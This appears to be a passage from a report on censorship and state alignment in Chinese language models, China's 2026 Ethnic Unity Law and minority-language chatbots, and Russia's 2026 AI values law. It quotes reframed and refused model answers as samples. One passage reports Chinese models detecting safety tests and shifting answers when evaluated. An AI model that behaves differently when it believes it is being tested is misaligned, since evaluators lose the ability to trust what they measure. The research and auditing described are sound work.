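*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares four Chinese models with five American ones, all from 2023 or 2025. In June 2023, Pan and Xu drew up 145 questions about events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, and topics of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model each question about 100 times. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot".

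When asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

Pan and Xu then checked whether answers contained the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers failed completely. The rate was about 8 percent for ChatGLM and for BaiChuan, the model that refused most, which is within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent.

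The models failed in several ways. One Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that creates a "clean space", without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. A third called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. This last answer may be an ordinary error by a model with little information about the subject, and Pan and Xu accept that some inaccurate answers arise this way.

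The restrictions also affected users with no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### From refusal to reframing

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) provides evidence of a change over time from nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. The researchers used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and listed the facts that a faithful answer to each should convey. They tested the models on several kinds of task in Chinese and English and collected 21,708 answers.

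Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged every answer. They marked refusal separately from reframing, which meant advancing the government's narrative against the listed facts, so a model that stopped refusing could still count as reframing. One tested model described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

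The study included four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models:

| Model | Refused | Reframed | Typical length of other answers, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that censorship has moved from refusal to reframing. Reframed answers rose by 28.2 percentage points, but refusals fell by only 4.4 points, so most of the additional reframed answers can't have replaced refusals. Many probably replaced brief descriptions that conveyed little. A model that writes four times as much, and perhaps recognises more of the events in the pictures, has more opportunities to adopt a narrative about them.

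Whether the models recognize a subject affects how they answer. The nine models reframed 36.5 percent of their answers and refused 25 percent when the researchers named a subject in words without showing a picture. They reframed 9.8 percent and refused 1.4 percent when shown a picture of the same subjects.

The four Qwen models also differ in size and design. Refusals rose again in the latest generation. All four models are small versions from one company, so the study can't show that other Chinese companies have made the same change.

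The seven Chinese models reframed 12.9 percent of their answers, compared with 4.0 percent for the two non-Chinese models. The gap was much wider for sensitive images than for harmless ones. However, the measured gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 than with Claude, and with only two non-Chinese models, the overall gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### The models of autumn 2026

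The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark on 28 September 2026 with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Taiwan, Tiananmen, human rights and internet censorship. It sorted answers by whether the model gave a balanced explanation, repeated the Party's position, evaded the question or refused. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report on the benchmark, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small.

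Models can have a low share of balanced answers for different reasons. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, so at most about a third of its answers could have been balanced. Other models wrote long answers that followed the official line. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's way of governing the internet.

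Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, so it has a commercial interest in making Chinese models look bad. As Jarvis AI notes, Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check the results.

On 12 October 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, published a broader comparison, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). It used hundreds of open-ended questions about China, covering facts, opinions and what governments ought to do. Each model received a score for "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1.

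In a chart of 25 models, the six with the strongest pro-China lean are Chinese, led by the old DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max and Hy4 Preview. But South Korea's Solar Pro 4 shows more pro-China lean than four Chinese models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows more than China's MiMo V2.6 Pro.

DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely did, and their lean came mostly from endorsing official positions. But some of their answers were highly critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. An official who strictly applied the ban on harming the national image would be unlikely to accept this answer in a service for the Chinese public.

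Vals also tested whether context changed a model's answers. In one experiment, a system prompt stated that a company in a particular country was using the model internally. Naming the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean, and naming mainland China made the answers of some models, not all of them Chinese, more favourable to China. These models can evidently give both kinds of answer, depending on the user's apparent country. This is a poor substitute for pluralism, since users in each country would still get only the view matched to that country.

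Chinese models also refused less and endorsed official positions less when Vals ran them as agents, using software that lets a model carry out programming tasks. Ozerov reports this as a tendency, without an established cause. Companies may train the restrictions mainly on ordinary conversations, in which case the restrictions would weaken when the surrounding instructions look different. The finding that R1 censored direct questions but not translations would fit this explanation.

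On some of Vals's practical tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, also inserted official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

### What a user can notice

A user can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but may assume that a fluent reframed answer is complete. On a measure of Overton pluralism, a reframed answer may score better than a refusal because it covers one reasonable view rather than none, yet it can leave the user with a false idea of how much disagreement exists. This harms a minority more than a majority, because the outsiders it might hope to persuade often won't notice that its view is missing, even though its own members will.

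Reframing can also damage steerable pluralism in a way that refusal doesn't. A user who asks for a dissident's argument may get a weak version and then the official rebuttal, and conclude that dissidents have no better case.

A model can score higher on measures of distributional pluralism by reframing a question than by refusing to answer it. In the conscription example, a model that gave only the majority view matched the population's views more closely than one that always declined. If the majority also holds the official position, a developer who replaces refusals with that position raises the model's score and makes the omission of other views harder to notice.

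Auditors can miss reframing too. Yang and colleagues found that a search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of refusals but only 4.6 percent of reframed answers. They did not measure how people reacted to the answers, so the claim that users overlook reframing rests on earlier research into misinformation. Some users would surely notice it. Pan and Xu suggest that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while less informed users want the facts and lose more when an answer is missing or wrong.

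Refusal isn't always the more honest choice, either. A model that refuses two thirds of sensitive questions also withholds much that the law permits it to say. For a user with no access to other sources, a partly reframed answer that mentions a protest may be more useful than a refusal.

### What the scores measure

None of these tests measures pluralism directly. Vals counts an answer as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority on a question of principle, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This measures favourability from one political standpoint. It can show how far models repeat the Chinese government's views, but a model at the other end of the scale isn't necessarily pluralistic, because it may condemn the government in every answer and never explain why many Chinese people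 support it.

Vals gives every mixed answer a score of zero. Readers of its chart can choose whether refusals count as zero, count as +1 or are excluded. If refusals count as zero, a model that offers Overton pluralism by setting out several views in every answer can get the same result as one that always refuses, or one that praises the government in half its answers and attacks it in the other half.

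Scoring answers on a single scale from pro-China to anti-China also hides many differences between dissenting views. A Chinese Marxist who thinks the Party has abandoned the workers and a liberal who wants free elections both criticise the government, but for nearly opposite reasons. A model could score as highly critical while giving only the liberal's reasons.

Aleph Alpha's category of balanced answers comes closer to Overton pluralism, but its results depend on what the company's scoring system accepts as balance. The 22-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small shows that models from non-Chinese developers can also fail this test.

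Yang and colleagues told their AI judges that a hedged or seemingly balanced answer could still promote the official narrative. This is sometimes true, but it means that judges have to interpret whether an answer is balanced or reframed. Three human experts who checked 200 answers agreed much less about reframing (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.97). The AI judges found fewer than half of the answers that most of the experts marked as reframed, so the published reframing rates are probably too low.

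All these tests compare answers with documented facts, official positions or a judge's idea of balance. None compares them with the range of opinions that people in China hold, so the tests can't establish distributional pluralism. They also don't show whether a model can faithfully present the case of a petitioner, a Maoist or a house-church Christian on request.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. When Vals forced models to answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more about which response the tester expected. Open-ended questions are probably a better guide to ordinary use, though models can still recognise them as tests.

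Many of the tests used an API or downloaded models, but users of Chinese apps may face further restrictions. In manual trials, Pan and Xu found that a service could also censor a whole conversation or an account. Ernie Bot sometimes asked the user to change the subject and then erased the earlier conversation from the history.

### Regulation, training data and company choice

Companies under the same law produce models that behave quite differently. In April 2026, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on subjects ranging from cuisine to political opposition. Claude then scored how far Chinese official positions had displaced the answer. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed in 69 percent of its English answers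 about the treatment of political opposition in other countries, compared with 19 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. Across the ten most sensitive topics, the English failure rates were 41 percent for Kimi, 35 percent for DeepSeek, about 14 percent for Qwen 3.5 and 8 percent for GLM-5.

All four models failed often on Taiwan, including Qwen and GLM, which had the lowest failure rates across the ten topics. When asked about other countries' policy on Taiwan, Qwen failed in 86 percent of cases and even GLM-5 failed in 42 percent. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. Companies seem to have some freedom in how widely they apply the official line, but less on the subjects that matter most to the Party.

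Some of the variation may have come from the test itself. CEIAS ran each question once in each language, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. These hosts may add system prompts or use modified versions of the models.

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, which is a bigger obstacle to measuring companies' discretion. A company may offer a less restricted model abroad without testing the limits of the law, so GLM-5.3 Flash's open criticism is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators tolerate. DeepSeek, by contrast, included restrictions in R1's downloadable weights, which people abroad could run without using any service in China. It may have done so only because one version for every market was cheaper.

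Chinese chatbots differ in how they handle politically sensitive questions. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu tested several models in early 2024, both on the open platform Hugging Face and on Chinese platforms. DeepSeek followed the Party line on both, whereas Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen sometimes answered differently depending on the platform. A later test of three chatbots, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them misleading. The law evidently allows companies to choose between refusal and reframing, even where neither response includes a dissenting view.

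Several findings suggest that regulation is a cause of the restrictions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions that Pan and Xu included. If weaker technology or different customers explained the refusals, the gap should have remained. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was released before the Interim Measures took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu also cite official reports that companies such as 360 improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a 2025 enforcement campaign. They stress that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the differences.

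In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in where the activity took place. Chinese models refused much more often when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country. Requests to mobilise people met more refusals than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

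This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that could bring people together. It also fits the Interim Measures' concern with services that have a "capacity for social mobilization". General caution or a simple dislike of criticism would be unlikely to produce it. A model may therefore be readier to voice a dissenting group's grievance than to help the group write an invitation to a meeting about it. However, the models also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

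Training data explain part of the behaviour. Waight and colleagues (2026) found that additional training on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. The official line may also pass from one model to another through training data. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 repeated the Chinese official line in 17 percent of its answers to Aleph Alpha's questions. Aleph Alpha suspects that the cause is about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million training examples, which DeepSeek and Qwen models had written, but it hasn't proved the connection.

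Training data alone don't explain the Chinese models' restrictions. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed much less between Chinese and English prompts than between Chinese and American models. They accept that training data may still contribute to the gap between the models.

Regulation and company choice are hard to separate, because developers decide how their models should answer while preparing for official tests. The law most plausibly determines which subjects carry a risk, and each company decides how broadly to restrict related subjects and whether its model should refuse a question or reframe it. As Liu, Yu and colleagues point out, Chinese and foreign models also differ in data, design and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the law. A better test would compare the service a company offers in mainland China with the version of the same model that it releases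 abroad.

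## Ethnic minorities in China and the 2026 Ethnic Unity Law

China officially recognises 55 ethnic minorities. According to *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, their combined population was more than 125 million in the 2020 census, or 8.89 percent of the total. The national standard for generative AI already requires developers to keep ethnic discrimination out of their models' answers. Since 1 July 2026, the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress has also banned content that undermines ethnic unity, without defining the term. A model's answers can comply with both rules if they are polite about Tibetans, Uyghurs and Mongolians but omit the political and cultural claims that some members of these groups make.

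### Schools, families and people abroad

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the law on 12 March 2026. Dang (2026), in *China*, reported 2,756 votes in favour, three against and three abstentions.

Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, compares the adopted Chinese text with two earlier drafts, and the comparison shows that the language rule became stricter. The September 2025 draft only required the state to ensure that children learned Mandarin. The December draft added a clause making Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools, and the final law keeps it in Article 15. An organisation that uses Mandarin and a minority language together in public must give Mandarin more prominence. The same article commits the state to respecting and protecting the study and use of minority languages, and to digitising them.

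Article 20 of the law requires parents to teach their children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese nation. It also forbids them to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity and progress.

Under Article 63, people and organisations outside China are liable if they undermine the country's ethnic unity or try to divide its ethnic groups. The article sets no penalty of its own and isn't limited to Chinese citizens. As written, it could apply to a foreign developer whose chatbot argues for Tibetan independence. It would be difficult to enforce against a company with no staff or property in China, but individuals may be easier to intimidate. Hood reports in *Fears Mount In Kazakhstan As Beijing's 'Ethnic Unity Law' Looms* that Chinese-born Turkic minorities in Kazakhstan already feel under pressure.

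### What the government and its critics mean by unity

The government presents the law as a way to hold a diverse country together and raise living standards in its minority regions. In Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), Hu Haifeng of the Xinjiang Academy of Social Sciences argues that every modern state has to counter separatism and protect equal rights. The article describes the language policy as balancing a common national language with the protection of minority languages. China Daily's *China rejects false claims about ethnic unity law* (2026) reports that a senior official rejected the charge that the law assimilates minorities. Chinese experts also defend the law's reach abroad as legitimate protection against separatists.

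Critics say the law demands conformity. Amnesty International's *China* (2026) argues that unity under the law means "political and ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party". Eight United Nations special rapporteurs wrote to Beijing about the law in April. According to Voice for Tibet's *UN Experts Raise Concerns*, they worry that officials could use its vague wording to suppress speech, academic work and cultural practices. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Manila Bulletin's *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation* (2026), objects that minorities can take part in the economy without their children having to give up a second language.

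The law's text supports the critics on language. Schools must teach mainly in Mandarin, and nobody may hinder a citizen from learning it. The law's commitment to minority languages is much less specific, and no clause entitles a child to lessons in one. Language Log's *Language Policy at the Chinese National People’s Congress (NPC)* quotes NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, as concluding that this support is meant to keep the languages from being forgotten, not to protect their everyday use. The preamble makes "increasing commonality" the direction of policy, though the government can point to Article 6, which tells the state to respect and tolerate differences, and to Article 8, which keeps the system of regional autonomy.

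### How the law affects chatbots

The law matters for chatbots because it widens the range of content that Chinese law forbids. It isn't a value requirement, because it doesn't make a model's release depend on the model's values.

Article 31 encourages the use of AI for exchanges between ethnic groups and the production of online content that shows their unity. It also forbids producing or spreading information containing "ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination" or other content that undermines ethnic unity and progress. The national standard's list of 31 risks includes a catch-all for anything else that laws prohibit, so a developer preparing a model for approval has good reason to treat whatever Article 31 forbids as a risk.

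Article 31 also requires network operators to delete such content when users post it, to keep records and to report it to the authorities. A private conversation with a chatbot may not count as a post, but the Interim Measures already require AI providers to stop and report illegal output. Article 19 requires online service providers to publicise the idea of a single Chinese national community. If officials applied this to chatbots, avoiding the subject might no longer be enough to comply.

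Some of these rules predate the law. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, point out that China banned online incitement to ethnic hatred in 2017 and since March 2020 has required platforms to police content that undermines ethnic unity. The new law puts the ban into a national statute and adds the duties for families and the liability abroad.

### Three questions a user might ask

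If a user asks whether Tibetan children should be taught in Tibetan, the model can safely explain the rule on Mandarin, the government's reasons for it, and the state's commitment to minority languages. The law also does not expressly stop it from mentioning that some parents want Tibetan-medium schools. Arguing for such schools is riskier, even without calling for independence. Dang reports critics' fears that the authorities could treat demands for cultural autonomy as separatism. A cautious developer may train the model to give only the official reasons, which would be reframing.

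How a model can answer questions about Uyghur religious practice depends largely on whether they concern the religion or the state. A model can explain why Muslims fast during Ramadan, and the rules against discrimination discourage it from mocking them. But if a user asks whether Uyghurs can practise their religion freely, an answer that includes reports of restrictions may conflict with Article 10, in which the state opposes using religion or human rights as a pretext for smearing China. Article 12 calls for "correct" views of religion, and Article 46 directs religious bodies to make religion more Chinese and adapt it to socialist society. An answer that describes only this policy would be safe for the developer but would omit the objections of believers who reject it.

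A mother in Inner Mongolia might ask a model to help her write to her son's school to request more lessons in Mongolian. Her letter could cite only the general promise to safeguard minority languages, whereas a complaint about a shop that refused to serve her because she is Mongolian could cite Article 59, which lets the authorities order the shop to stop. Getting help with a petition for other parents to sign would be harder still, because Chinese models are more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion.

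The law doesn't give examples of content that undermines unity, so developers have to guess how officials would judge such answers.

### Protection from discrimination and a voice for minorities

Non-discrimination concerns how a model treats a group and its members. It rules out slurs, stereotypes and worse service for a user with a Uyghur name. Representation concerns whether the group's own views, including ones the majority or the government dislikes, appear in the model's answers. Chinese rules require non-discrimination. Article 5 of the new law prohibits discriminating against or oppressing any ethnic group, which adds to the discrimination tests in the AI standard. No comparable rule requires a model to express what members of a minority think.

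The two can even conflict. Article 31 treats hatred and discrimination as examples of content that undermines unity, so the same sentence that protects a Tibetan from insults could be used against a Tibetan who accuses the state of discrimination. Undermining unity can lead to police penalties or, if it amounts to a crime, prosecution. But for denying someone a job or a service because of their ethnicity, Article 59 provides only for corrective orders, warnings and public criticism, unless another law sets a higher penalty.

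Ethnic minorities make up less than a tenth of China's population, so omitting views that only they hold would barely change a model's score on a national measure of distributional pluralism. An auditor would have to measure each group separately to detect the omission.

Even the protection from discrimination is incomplete, because the models that Lopez and Ottinger tested still wrote hate speech when asked to in Kazakh and Mongolian. One plausible reason is that developers do most of their safety training and filtering in Chinese and English, so the restrictions work less well in languages with little data. The same weakness might let a model produce forbidden political claims in Kazakh, but the hate-speech result doesn't show this.

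### DeepZang and other Tibetan models

A few days after the legislature adopted the law, the Lhasa company Choknor launched DeepZang, a model that works in Tibetan, Chinese and English. According to *DeepZang is released!* (2026), it is the first Tibetan model in China to complete the national filing for generative AI. Xinhua's *Tibetan large language model DeepZang unveiled in China* (2026) reports that the company has collected nearly 70 million entries of parallel text and that the product also translates and transcribes speech. *DeepZang, first AI model in Tibetan language, unveiled* (Guo and Nyima, 2026) describes it as a tool for education and public services.

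The company also has a political aim. According to Tibetan Review's *China launches ‘World’s first Tibetan large language model’* (2026), the company's chairman said DeepZang should give users worldwide an authentic source on Tibetan culture, history and politics, and so prevent the spread of "distorted ideologies and values".

The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, examined DeepZang's answers to questions in Tibetan. Its report, *Deepzang*, translates five exchanges and describes several others. The model declined to explain what "Tibet independence" means, calling the question sensitive. It also refused questions about the Tibetan national anthem, books on Tibetan political history and self-immolation protests, telling users to ask about "legally compliant content". When asked whether Tibet was historically part of China, it replied that Tibet had been since ancient times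 and that nobody should therefore harm ethnic unity.

The model's answer about the Dalai Lama correctly traced the title to a sixteenth-century meeting with a Mongol ruler and mentioned the present Dalai Lama's Nobel Peace Prize. It then accused him of betraying the motherland and called him "a hypocrite wearing a religious mask". The answer contained no slur against Tibetans as a people, but it used their own language to insult a man many Tibetan Buddhists revere as their spiritual leader, and it left out why they honour him.

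This trial shows that DeepZang both refuses and reframes, but not how often it does either. The campaign group, which opposes Chinese policy in Tibet, chose sensitive questions and did not put them to other models. The published exchanges also don't cover schooling. The filing doesn't show that officials approved these particular answers, since the regulator doesn't publish its tests.

DeepZang may still be useful for everyday tasks. Passang (2026) writes in *DeepZang, Monlam Think, and the Future of Tibetan AI* that it is, on its face, "a welcome and necessary development". Some users on the Chinese video platform Douyin praised its support for Tibetan, while others complained about translation errors and about paying for it when DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao are free.

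Tibetans in exile had already built their own system, Monlam AI. The Monlam Tibetan IT Research Center in Dharamsala, India, led by the monk Geshe Lobsang Monlam, launched it in 2023 to help preserve Tibetan culture and Buddhist texts. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, China has blocked access to it. The group doesn't report how Monlam AI answers political questions, so there is no basis for calling it more pluralistic. An exile model could also underrepresent some views, such as those of Tibetans who support the Party or welcome schooling in Mandarin.

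University researchers have mostly worked on language ability. *From Curated Data to Scalable Models* describes a Tibetan model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and trained further on 72 gigabytes of Tibetan text, along with Chinese and English text. The researchers built their own tests because no standard Tibetan benchmarks existed. Sha, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Tibetan-LLaMA 2*, adapted a Llama model to understand and write Tibetan. Such models may inherit political stances from their base models, but grammar or translation benchmarks wouldn't reveal those stances.

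### Uyghur and Mongolian models

Some work on other minority languages is for monitoring their speakers. Turkistan Times, citing a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a government-backed laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models for Uyghur, Mongolian, Tibetan and Korean. Researchers there collect internet data from minority regions and aim to build systems for public-opinion analysis and online security. The laboratory's stated purpose is to "maintain national stability and ethnic unity". Uyghurs can't necessarily use a model to express complaints just because it understands Uyghur well enough to detect them.

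Lopez and Ottinger predict that AI will help enforce the new law by finding and reporting forbidden content, learning minority languages from data the state collects, and producing both approved content and intelligence on people the state wants to watch. They argue that only AI can supply enough labour to enforce such a broad law. However, they found that the state's progress in building minority-language data hasn't reached the commercial models people use. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) also gives reason to doubt that enforcement will soon be fully automatic. It reports that Chinese companies were still advertising in 2025 for human content reviewers with "political acumen", and that a few of the advertisements asked for skills in languages other than Chinese.

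There are no known tests of how Uyghur or Mongolian models built in China answer political or religious questions, and no known systematic tests of how mainstream models such as Qwen and DeepSeek answer them in Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian. Pan and Xu used Chinese and English, as did Yang and colleagues. Their results may not apply to languages in which the models were trained on far less text and the restrictions may work differently.

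Researchers could ask a model the same questions in Chinese and in Uyghur and check separately for slurs and for missing viewpoints. It would be much harder to find out whether the answers match what Uyghurs in China think, because people who could be punished for undermining ethnic unity have good reason to give a pollster the official answer. A model trained to match such a survey would repeat those guarded answers as if they were Uyghurs' actual opinions.

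## Russia's 2026 law and its values test

Russia's AI law, which Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026, requires developers to show that their model conforms to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" only if they want one of two official statuses that bring state support. Russian developers, unlike Chinese ones, don't need official acceptance before they open a chatbot to the public, and the law doesn't ban foreign models. Its effect on pluralism will depend mainly on how many uses the government reserves for approved models and on who writes the answers that examiners treat as correct.

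### From the March draft to the July law

The Ministry of Digital Development published a much stricter draft in mid-March 2026. According to www1.ru (2026), it required sovereign and national models to be made entirely by Russian citizens and companies, using only Russian data. It also limited foreign models in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure, and required labels on AI-generated content. A third category, "trusted" models, was meant for government systems and critical infrastructure.

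Companies objected that the rules would raise their costs, delay products and drive development abroad. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill*, they also pointed out that no Russian model met the definition of a sovereign one, because all used foreign components and open datasets. Many Russian services run on open foreign models such as DeepSeek, so a ban would have shut down working products. The law firm Denuo's update *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts from the presidential council on civil legislation found conflicts with the Civil Code and a threat to the foundations of copyright.

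In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it a law on "supporting" AI. It dropped the trusted category, the demand for exclusively Russian data, the ban on cross-border AI services, the liability rules and compulsory labelling. These cuts spared companies some costs and restrictions on foreign technology. But Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* notes that the bill kept its reference to traditional values, which had also drawn questions.

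The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill in two days, holding the first reading on 7 July and the other two on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July. Some news reports of the signing are dated 27 July, but Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) says the law was officially published on Sunday, 26 July. APN's *Яндекс представил бенчмарк для проверки ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) quotes the law's official designation as No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026.

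### Sovereign and national models

The law covers large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that have at least one billion parameters and that developers can use to build other software. These include GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, and YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, as well as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The law does not cover a shop's recommendation system.

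Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for the two statuses. The table's last row comes from an industry source quoted by the Russian news outlet RBC in June 2026.

| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company under Russian control | Company under Russian control |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage and can reproduce the whole process, including training | The developer determines the essential characteristics and may use open-source components, including foreign models |
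| Servers | In Russia, in Russian-owned data centres | In Russia, in Russian-owned data centres |
| Check against Russian law and traditional values | Required | Required |
| Expected holder | Sber | Yandex |

Russian control means the state, or Russian citizens without another nationality, hold more than half the votes, so a foreign partner can own a minority share.

For models with a status, the government can offer money, property, guarantees and information, and can open data from state information systems for training. Their developers may also train on copyrighted works that are publicly available or that they obtained lawfully. Denuo expects this use to be free. Under plans that officials and companies discussed in August, approved models would also get preference in government purchasing.

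### How voluntary the test is

A company can sell a chatbot in Russia even if its model has neither sovereign nor national status, and no rule requires every model on the market to take the values test. But from 1 March 2027, the government may define cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that, according to the explanatory note, this restriction is mainly meant for state information systems, but the final list of cases could be longer.

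The length of that list matters more for pluralism than the number of models that seek a status. If it covers only internal government databases, few citizens will notice. Digital Economy, which hosted the August talks, named education and public services as the first areas for approved models. If the government reserved school software for approved models, the values test would shape what pupils read and would no longer be optional for developers who want to sell to schools.

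The change would also be slow, because the reservation doesn't apply until 1 September 2032 to information systems that use a model created or operating by 1 March 2027, as long as the data stay in Russia. Outside the reserved uses, people may still use foreign models, although businesses that enter personal data into them risk breaking Russia's data protection law.

A large developer may still have little real choice. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch, argued that the law would cement a monopoly for Sber and Yandex. If support goes mostly to those two companies, smaller competitors with unapproved models will find it harder to survive, and users will have fewer alternatives. Kasperskaya lobbies for other parts of the Russian software industry, so her argument is also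 a competitor's complaint.

### The official case

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko has presented the statuses as a way to identify Russian AI so that the state can support it and encourage its use in critical fields. Putin gave a more political reason at a conference in Moscow on 26 November 2026, saying that a model trained on alien values "imperceptibly suggests those very values to millions of users" and shapes their consciousness. Vesti's *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети* (2026), a state television report, adds that Putin considered this fear scientifically confirmed that year and wanted Russia to set its own standards for how its models behave.

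Kommersant's *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026) reported that Putin also warned that a foreign supplier could "press a button" and switch off a system Russia depends on. Domestic servers and control over development address this danger directly, but a values test doesn't, since a model could give perfect answers about patriotism and still depend on a foreign supplier.

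The experiment by Waight and colleagues with Chinese state media gives some support to the claim about hidden influence. But a model that has learned the Russian state's preferred values would also spread them unnoticed, including to Russians who don't share them.

Some critics see the policy as part of a longer campaign. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026), an essay by the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva, traces that campaign to the Moscow protests of 2011, after which the Kremlin began to treat Western values as a security threat. It quotes Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, who said in 2024 that GigaChat and ChatGPT have "a different understanding of good and evil". The essay was published in May, and its main example is the proposed limits on foreign models. The final law contains no such general limits, which weakens the example,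 though Putin's November speech fits the argument well.

### The values in Decree 809

The government doesn't plan to write a new list of values for AI, because Presidential Decree 809 of November 2022 already contains one. It names:

- life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms
- patriotism, civic-mindedness, and service to the Fatherland and responsibility for its fate
- high moral ideals, a strong family, creative labour, and the priority of the spiritual over the material
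- humanism, mercy, justice, collectivism, mutual aid and mutual respect
- historical memory, the continuity of generations, and the unity of the peoples of Russia

Much of this list would be uncontroversial almost anywhere. Human rights and freedoms come near the beginning, and the AI law's principles also include them, along with respect for human free will. A developer could cite both texts to defend a model that explains the views of religious minorities or conscientious objectors.

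The same list can support conflicting answers. If a Tatar parent asks whether schools should teach more in Tatar, "human rights and freedoms" and "the continuity of generations" favour an answer that takes the request seriously. An examiner who puts "the unity of the peoples of Russia" first might prefer an answer that stresses Russian as the common language. The decree doesn't rank the values and provides no way to settle such conflicts.

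Other passages are less open. The decree credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism, Judaism and other religions with shaping the traditional values, but it gives Orthodoxy a special role. It also describes a "destructive ideology" that includes denying patriotism and promoting "non-traditional sexual relations". An examiner who also reads these passages has less room to accept dissent than the list of values alone suggests.

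### Several laboratories or one institute

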